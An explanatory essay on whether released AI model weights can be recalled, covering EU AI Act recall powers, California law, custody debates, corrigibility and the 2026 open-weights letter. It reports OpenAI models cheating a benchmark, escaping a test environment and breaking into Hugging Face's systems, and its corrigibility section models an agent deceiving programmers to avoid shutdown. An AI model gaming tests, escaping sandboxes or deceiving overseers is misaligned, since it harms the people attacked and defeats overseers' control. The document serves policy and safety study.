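Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, according to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law from the same senator. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports*, a news article from before the law passed, reports that SB 53 does not make developers liable for harm their models do. Under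 SB 53, a large developer that publishes the weights of such a model must explain how it manages the risks, but it does not have to be able to shut down even its own copies.

### Recall and withdrawal in the AI Act

The EU AI Act takes the word "recall" from the law on ordinary products. Article 3 defines the recall of an AI system as any measure that aims to return the system to its provider (roughly, its developer), take it out of service or disable it after deployers have received it. Withdrawal is any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Withdrawal is close to taking down a download page, while recall is close to disabling the copies people already have.

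Both definitions depend on what a measure aims to do, so a measure that leaves many copies running could still count as a recall. The definition of recall also covers only systems held by deployers, and the Act does not count people who use AI for private, non-professional purposes as deployers. A hobbyist's copy therefore seems to fall outside it.

The EU AI Act defines recall in Article 3 for AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, but not for the general-purpose models inside them. *Article 93* nevertheless allows the Commission to request that a model's provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A court would probably apply the definition for systems to models as well.

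A systemic risk is one that comes from the abilities of the most capable models and could spread widely enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Open-source models are normally exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but those that pose a systemic risk are not, and their providers must assess and reduce the risk just as providers of hosted models do.

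Some open-weight models are well above the threshold. Andreessen Horowitz cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that put Llama 3.1 405B at more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. (Meta has until August 2027 to bring that model into line with the Act, because it came out before the rules for such models took effect.)

### A recall request for a model with two million downloads

Suppose a company in Singapore publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk. After two million downloads, the European Commission finds that the model gives serious help to people who want to attack power grids, and asks the company to withdraw and recall it. The company's location is no defence, because the Commission states that the rules apply to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based.

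The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, may begin with a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the company's promises binding and close the case under Article 93(3). An explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also gives providers the procedural rights they have under EU product law. If the dialogue fails, the company could still do some of what the Commission wants.

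| Step | Can the company do it? | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| Close its own service to EU users | Yes, at once | Every downloaded copy |
| Delete its official download page | Yes | Copies on other pages and on users' machines |
| Have hubs remove other people's uploads | It can ask, but an open licence gives it little ground to insist | Uploads on hubs that refuse, and torrents |
| Make outside hosts stop | Only where it has a contract that allows this | Hosts with no such contract |
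| Warn users and publish repaired weights | Yes | Copies whose holders ignore or never see the warning |
| Disable copies on other people's machines | No | All of them |

The company might not even have to delete its page for everyone. The Act's definition of "making available", given in Springlex's annotated *Article 93 Power to request measures*, covers supply on the EU market, so a company could argue that blocking European visitors was enough. Someone in Brazil could then download the weights and send them to a friend in Germany.

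The EU AI Act does not mention copies that a provider cannot recall, but three of its provisions make a fine for failing to recall them unlikely. The Commission may request a measure only where it is "necessary and appropriate", and an impossible measure is probably neither. The definition of recall requires only an aim, so a company that deleted its model page, warned its users and wrote to every hub could say that it had carried out a recall. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider only if its failure was intentional or negligent.

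A company that ignores a feasible request could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, the maximum fine would be €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is only €6 million.

The Commission would have a stronger case if it focused on the company's conduct before the release. The provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, so a company that published the weights without checking whether the model could help people attack power grids may have broken this duty. The Commission could then fine the company for a decision it controlled rather than for failing to collect two million files.

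These rules are untested. The Commission could begin enforcing them only on 2 August 2026, and as of early December there appears to be no public case of it asking a provider to recall a model. It may have held dialogues in private.

### Duties that someone can carry out

A law that orders a company to recall a model cannot give the company access to copies on other people's computers. Lawmakers who want the duty to work have to decide what to do about those copies.

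Legislators can exempt copies outside the developer's control from shutdown duties, as California's did in SB 1047. This spares developers an impossible task, but it does nothing about a dangerous copy on someone else's machine.

They can also put duties on the companies that run or distribute the model. Article 93 does little here because it applies only to providers, and a hub or host does not become one just by passing on somebody else's weights. But other parts of the AI Act let national authorities order a business that uses a non-compliant AI system to correct it or stop using it. As with Kimi K3, such orders would work better for large models than for small ones.

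Or they can restrict release, through a rule such as SB 1047's ban on publishing models with an unreasonable risk. This is the only approach that can do much about private copies, because it applies before they exist. It also has the biggest downside if those judging the risk are too cautious, because the public then loses a model that would have done little harm.

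## Whether the loss of recall justifies keeping weights in one party's hands

Some people argue that developers should keep their most powerful models to themselves because nobody can recall released weights. This argument depends on further assumptions, which both sides of the debate often leave unstated. A government or a group of companies could hold the only copies instead, and any holder might fail to stop a model in time. The argument also depends on how much danger a release would add and what the holder might do with its power.

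### Four claims that people run together

The argument usually passes through four claims. The table shows what someone must add to get from each claim to the next.

| From | To | What someone must add |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can recall released weights | Recall requires exclusive custody | Recall fails because holders can refuse, and no lock or law reliably prevents this |
| Recall requires exclusive custody | The developer should be the custodian | Recall is worth what it costs, and the developer would be a better custodian than anyone else |
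| The developer should be the custodian | Powerful models should not be released | The developer should not be free to give up custody, because release would do more harm than good |

Both sides accept that released weights cannot be recalled. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending open-weight models, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, wrote in its own position three days later that released weights "cannot be withdrawn". Yet the letter opposes a ban, and Anthropic says it has never advocated one.

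Someone could also accept either of the last two claims without the other. They could oppose releasing powerful models but want a government to hold the weights. Or they could want each developer to hold its own weights and be free to publish them at any time, which is roughly how things work now. Moonshot, for example, held the weights of Kimi K3 for eleven days and then published them.

### The argument for exclusive custody

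The claim that recall requires exclusive custody rests on a short argument:

1. To recall a model is to change or disable every copy of it.
2. A holder who is independent of the party ordering the recall can refuse.
3. So that party can be sure of a recall only if no holder is independent of it.

The argument is sound, but it only addresses whether a recall is certain to succeed. A recall can also succeed because every holder agrees to it, which is quite possible when there are few holders. If 20 companies had the only copies of a model, and each had an independent 99% chance of complying, the chance that all 20 would comply would be about 82%. With 1,000 holders, it would be about one in 23,000.

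The argument also relies on a strict definition of recall, under which a developer that disabled 95% of copies would not have recalled the model, even though doing so would prevent most of the harm from an accidental fault. Custody matters more when one surviving copy is enough to do great harm. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, point out that an attacker on critical infrastructure may need to find only one serious weakness, which might take only a few runs of a model.

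A lock or a court order might prevent a holder from refusing a recall. But a model with an unbreakable lock would no longer be fully open-weight, and court orders don't reach many people who have a copy at home.

### Who could be the custodian

The argument from loss of recall does not require a developer to be the sole holder of the weights. A state could keep a model in a national laboratory, several companies could hold it jointly, or a developer could share it with hosts that had agreed to follow the developer's instructions. Anthropic and the cloud companies that served Claude Fable 5 formed a closed group of this last kind.

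A consortium would need a rule about who can order a recall. If all the members must agree, any one of them can block it, just as an independent holder of the weights could defeat a recall by refusing to take part. If any member can order it alone, recall is quick, but each member can cut off all the others. A majority vote avoids both problems only if the members who lose the vote cannot keep their copies running.

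One party can hold the weights while another decides who may use them. Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access, with open weights for modest teaching models and controlled access for the most capable ones. They want regulators to run the system and prefer an independent body to certify each model's tier. Under such a system, a developer could keep a model on its own machines while somebody else decided when to shut it off.

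There are still practical reasons to choose the developer. It already has the weights, so leaving them there doesn't create another place they could be stolen from. Its engineers know how the model was trained and are probably best able to repair it. But the developer loses money when it shuts a model off, and it may go bankrupt or take little notice of foreign regulators, as DeepSeek did in Italy.

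A government has no sales to protect, but it might use the model for surveillance or against its opponents. Anthropic most fears that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful models and use them for military domination or to repress their own people. It adds that such a model might be trained in secret and never released. Government custody could therefore allow recall and still be dangerous. The need for recall doesn't determine who should hold the weights, because that depends on whether a company's commercial interests or a government's misuse of the model is the greater risk in a particular country.

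### How recall can fail with only one custodian

Exclusive custody makes recall possible, but theft, late detection or unwillingness can defeat it. Let t be the chance that someone steals the weights before a fault comes to light, d the chance that the custodian detects the fault in time, and w the chance that it is then willing to act. If these are independent, the chance of a timely recall is

(1 − t) × d × w.

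With t at 5%, d at 80% and w at 70%, the result is about 53%. These numbers are invented, but they show how three fairly good chances can combine into a mediocre one. In this example, comparing release with a perfect recall would make custody look nearly twice as valuable as it is.

Detection was a problem in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face even though OpenAI had the power to stop them. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that the models were trying to cheat on a benchmark when they broke out of a test environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw and entered Hugging Face's systems.

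According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the attack began with a malicious dataset that ran code on a company machine. The attackers collected passwords and other credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, partly with AI tools, but did not yet know which model was behind it. OpenAI (2026) published its statement on 21 July. The five-day gap shows that a victim may not know which custodian to contact, though it does not show when OpenAI first noticed.

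The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models "cuts against a walled garden approach", since no open weights were involved. The incident does refute the idea that a model is safe because its developer holds every copy, but it does not show that releasing the weights would have been safer. OpenAI could still retrain or restrict its models after the attack. If the weights had been public, anyone could have kept using the versions that carried it out.

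A custodian may also know about a fault and decline to act, perhaps because it honestly disagrees that the fault is a problem. Anthropic thought the bypass in Fable 5 was minor and shut the model off only because the government ordered it to. Whether or not Anthropic was right, a custodian that judges its own product has a reason to find faults minor. Outside inspection might raise both d and w without anyone having to move the weights.

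### What corrigibility means for separate copies

Corrigibility concerns how a model responds when people try to use the power that custody gives them over it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the idea in *Corrigibility* (2015), calling a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. At a minimum, it should let its programmers change it or turn it off, not deceive or manipulate them, and repair its safety measures or report when they break. It should also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, and any new agents it builds should be corrigible too.

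This is harder than it sounds. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that chooses whatever action gives it the highest expected score. It has a shutdown button, and it gets one score for its work if nobody presses the button and another for shutting down if somebody does. With p as the chance that the programmers press the button, v as the score for work and s as the score for shutting down, the expected score is

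(1 − p) × v + p × s.

For example, suppose an agent gets a value v of 10 if it keeps running and s of 2 if it is shut down, and the probability p of shutdown is 50%. It expects 6. It could also spend effort deceiving the programmers, which would lower v to 9 but cut p to 10%. It would then expect 8.3, so it does better by deceiving them. Raising s to 20 creates the opposite problem. The agent expects 15 if it behaves normally but 18.9 if it gives up one unit of v to raise p to 90%, so it might do something alarming just to get itself shut down.

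If s is also 10, the agent expects 10 whatever the programmers do, so interfering with the button would only waste effort. Soares and colleagues show that matching the scores works in this simple case, but they knew of no design that met all their conditions. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) claims to provide a method that meets most of them for any goal, with an extension for the requirement about new agents.

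Even a complete solution would leave open who controls the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues write about "the programmers", as if the people who built a system also ran it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe corrigibility as following the instructions of "a human overseer". With a downloaded model, the overseer is most naturally the person running the copy, who can shut down only that copy.

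Suppose 1,000 people each run a copy of a perfectly corrigible model, one that accepts every change its holder makes. The developer finds a serious fault, but 400 holders never hear about it or ignore the warning. Their copies keep the fault even though they would accept a repair. Corrigibility does not help against a malicious holder either, because the copy will also accept harmful changes.

| | The model accepts correction | The model resists correction |
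|---|---|---|
| One party holds every copy | That party can correct them all | That party controls the machines but may not notice the resistance in time |
| Many people hold copies | Each can correct their own copy, and nobody can correct them all | Each has to overcome the resistance separately, and some may fail |

A developer might try to train a model to accept correction only from the developer. The model would need a secure way to recognise the developer's orders, and anyone with a copy could disconnect it from the internet or fine-tune the loyalty away. According to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, researchers could modify all 21 of the leading open-weight models they tested to get past their safeguards. They did not test loyalty to a developer, but there is little reason to expect that such training would be much harder to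 remove.

The requirement about new agents does not solve this problem either, because it covers only agents that the model builds. People make most derivatives by altering the weights, and the model has no influence over those people, however corrigible it was when they downloaded it.

Developers should still make open-weight models corrigible, because the shutdown fault that Fangcun found in a DeepSeek model would be a nuisance or worse to every honest company running it. Corrigibility helps protect holders from their own copies, but protecting other people from a holder who refuses to act would require keeping the weights in one party's hands.

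### The case for custody

Seger and colleagues give the fullest argument for keeping some models closed. They accept that open-source software has done much good, but doubt that open-sourcing very capable AI models will do the same. Openness helps software defenders because a flaw is usually easy to repair, the repair usually works completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. But a fault in a model may have no known cause or complete repair, and the developer cannot make those who hold copies install a fix.

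Seger and colleagues take this reasoning from earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe on when publishing a technology helps attackers more than defenders. The factors include whether attackers could have got the same knowledge anyway, how easily each side can use it, and how hard it is to find and distribute a remedy. Seger and colleagues think open models compare badly with open software on most of these factors, though they call their overall conclusion tentative.

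Releasing a model's weights can also make closed models easier to attack. Researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA-2, to compute strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights the researchers did not have. A developer that releases a model may therefore expose its competitors' users to attack as well as its own.

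In 2023 Seger and colleagues wrote that AI had arguably not yet reached the level where the most extreme risks begin. That is less reassuring now, because in February 2026 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help some state weapons programmes. But Seger and colleagues say only that some models will be too risky to release "at least initially", and they add that release may become safe as society gets better at coping.

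Casper and colleagues, including Elizabeth Seger, supply much of the technical evidence for keeping weights closed, such as how easily someone who has the weights can remove safeguards. But they do not conclude that developers should keep them closed. They call use without central control "key" to the benefits of open models, which include spreading power more widely, and they want better ways to make release safe.

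Anthropic worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. If that is right, giving attackers and defenders the same model would favour the attackers, and a recall after the first attack would come too late. This is probably the best reason to keep a particular model closed, because the possible harm is enormous and a single copy may be enough to cause it.

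The biology argument applies only to models that give this kind of help, so it does not justify withholding a model that writes good software but knows little about viruses. Even for a dangerous model, keeping the weights with one developer achieves little if another soon releases something similar. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra safety tests, and that within weeks of its release DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations.

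A delay can still be useful because it gives defenders time to prepare. But a developer that waits until it is certain a model is safe may wait forever. Anyone who argues for withholding weights "at least initially" should say what evidence would be enough to release them.

### The marginal-risk argument

Defenders of release reply that critics often overlook how much dangerous knowledge is already available. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) proposes a framework for judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what existing technology already poses. If a criminal can already get the same help from a search engine, keeping the weights secret will not protect the victims.

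In its 2024 report, the NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk must be greater with open weights than with a hosted model, and greater than the risk from smaller AI models and other technologies, such as search engines. The future release must also add to the risk from weights that people can already download.

Suppose a new open-weight model can help people write convincing fraudulent emails. Its holders can remove its safeguards, so the risk is greater than with a hosted model. But if people can already download a model that writes such emails equally well, the new release adds little risk. A model with a new ability to find weaknesses in power stations would add a risk that existing models don't pose. According to Toh and Jain's summary of the NTIA's report, the agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but that the government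 should build the capacity to monitor models and act if they became more dangerous.

This method is fairer than counting every harm an open model could do. It also keeps the loss of recall from deciding the question alone, because being unable to recall a harmless model does little damage. But the NTIA added two cautions that advocates of release sometimes leave out. It said that the existence of one unsafe model doesn't justify releasing another. It also acknowledged that evidence of a serious risk might appear only after the release of the model that caused it.

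Late evidence is a serious problem when release is permanent, because a government that waits for proof may get it after nobody can recall the model. Worst-case tests before release can reduce this problem. According to Özcan and colleagues, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks and concluded that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models. OpenAI made this marginal-risk judgment before release, but it was judging its own product without outside oversight.

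The NTIA's conclusion is also more than two years old. Open-weight models have since come much closer to the best hosted ones, so evidence from 2024 cannot show that today's releases are safe. The NTIA's method is still useful, but somebody has to reapply it to each new model.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

The release of Kimi K3 revived the dispute in Washington. Technology companies feared that the government would restrict open-weight models, and Microsoft organised a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July. Nvidia's copy lists 25 original signatories, including Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. OpenAI and Google signed later, and by 3 August the letter had more than 270 names. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) considered the companies' fear reasonable after what had happened to Claude Fable 5.

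The letter argues that open weights let organisations choose a model that suits their budget, keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. It also argues that closed models are not safe by default, because they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect and relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". It adds that open models let many researchers look for faults and develop safeguards.

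Anthropic agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. It rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. It thought the opposite was at least as likely, and said the question should be settled by testing before release.

The letter's comparison of open models with open-source software combines two kinds of defence. In the first, people find and repair faults in the model itself. Seger and colleagues' objection is strong here, because a repair does not reach holders who refuse it. In the second, people use the model to find and repair faults in something else, such as a company's network. The letter's case is much stronger for this kind, because it can work even if nobody updates the model.

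Money may influence both sides. Axios observes that companies such as Nvidia, which sells chips, gain from every additional model, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that only they hold. OpenAI signed anyway, so business interests do not explain everything. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Amodei denies that his company wants to protect itself from competition. Readers have good reason to check both camps' arguments, but an argument can be right even if the company making it stands to profit.

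Nvidia replied to safety concerns by saying that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems". People do misuse hosted models too, but the remedies differ once someone discovers the misuse.

### The power to patch is also a power to cut off

A party that can repair every copy of a model can also make every copy worse. It might weaken the model to save money, remove political topics at a government's request, or end service to a customer it dislikes. Users of a hosted model may not notice a small change, while people who downloaded the model can keep the version that worked.

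The Fable 5 suspension showed that governments can use this power too. The Next Web finds much the same argument in Anthropic's June complaint and the July letter, that a restriction takes a capability away only from people who follow the rules. The comparison is fair up to a point, but Anthropic was objecting to the sudden suspension of a model already in use. One can oppose that and still want tests before someone publishes weights permanently.

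Contracts and laws could limit a custodian's power without anyone releasing the weights. A contract might require notice before a model changes, or guarantee that the old version stays available for a year. Customers can also spread their work among several hosted models. These protections would help with ordinary commercial disputes but do little against a government that can override the contract or order several suppliers to stop at once. People who fear their own government therefore have a stronger reason to want open weights than people who only distrust a supplier.

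A hosted model's safeguards can also block legitimate users. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, it first tried hosted models, but their safeguards did not distinguish a company investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. It then turned to GLM-5.2, which it used to reconstruct the sequence of the attack, list the credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

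The providers of the hosted models could fix part of this problem by approving trusted security teams in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them. But the stolen credentials in the records would still have gone to an outside company, which Hugging Face was glad to avoid. A team that had not sought approval before an attack might also lose time waiting for it. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines.

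Hugging Face adds that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". GLM-5.2 was already public and was good enough for the job. The case supports keeping some capable open models available to defenders, but it is little evidence on whether developers should release a much more dangerous one.

### Who should decide on release

Someone can take the loss of recall seriously without trusting developers to decide whether to release weights. Özcan and colleagues complain that release now depends entirely on each developer's judgment. They propose shared standards, with stricter conditions for more capable models and, in some cases, access only for verified users. Anthropic wants mandatory tests for both open and closed models, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment (whether a model reliably does what people intend).

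These proposals accept that nobody can undo a release, so they move the decision to release away from the company that profits from it. They don't require the developer to keep the weights permanently. A model that passed could go to the public, while one that failed might stay with its developer or go to another custodian.

Even if open and closed models take the same tests, it makes sense to require a wider margin of safety from open-weight models, because if one passes by mistake, nobody can fix every copy. Anthropic also says that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese government would have to take part. It thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because China has an interest in preventing them too. Without an agreement on testing, a developer in one country could publish a model that had failed another country's tests.
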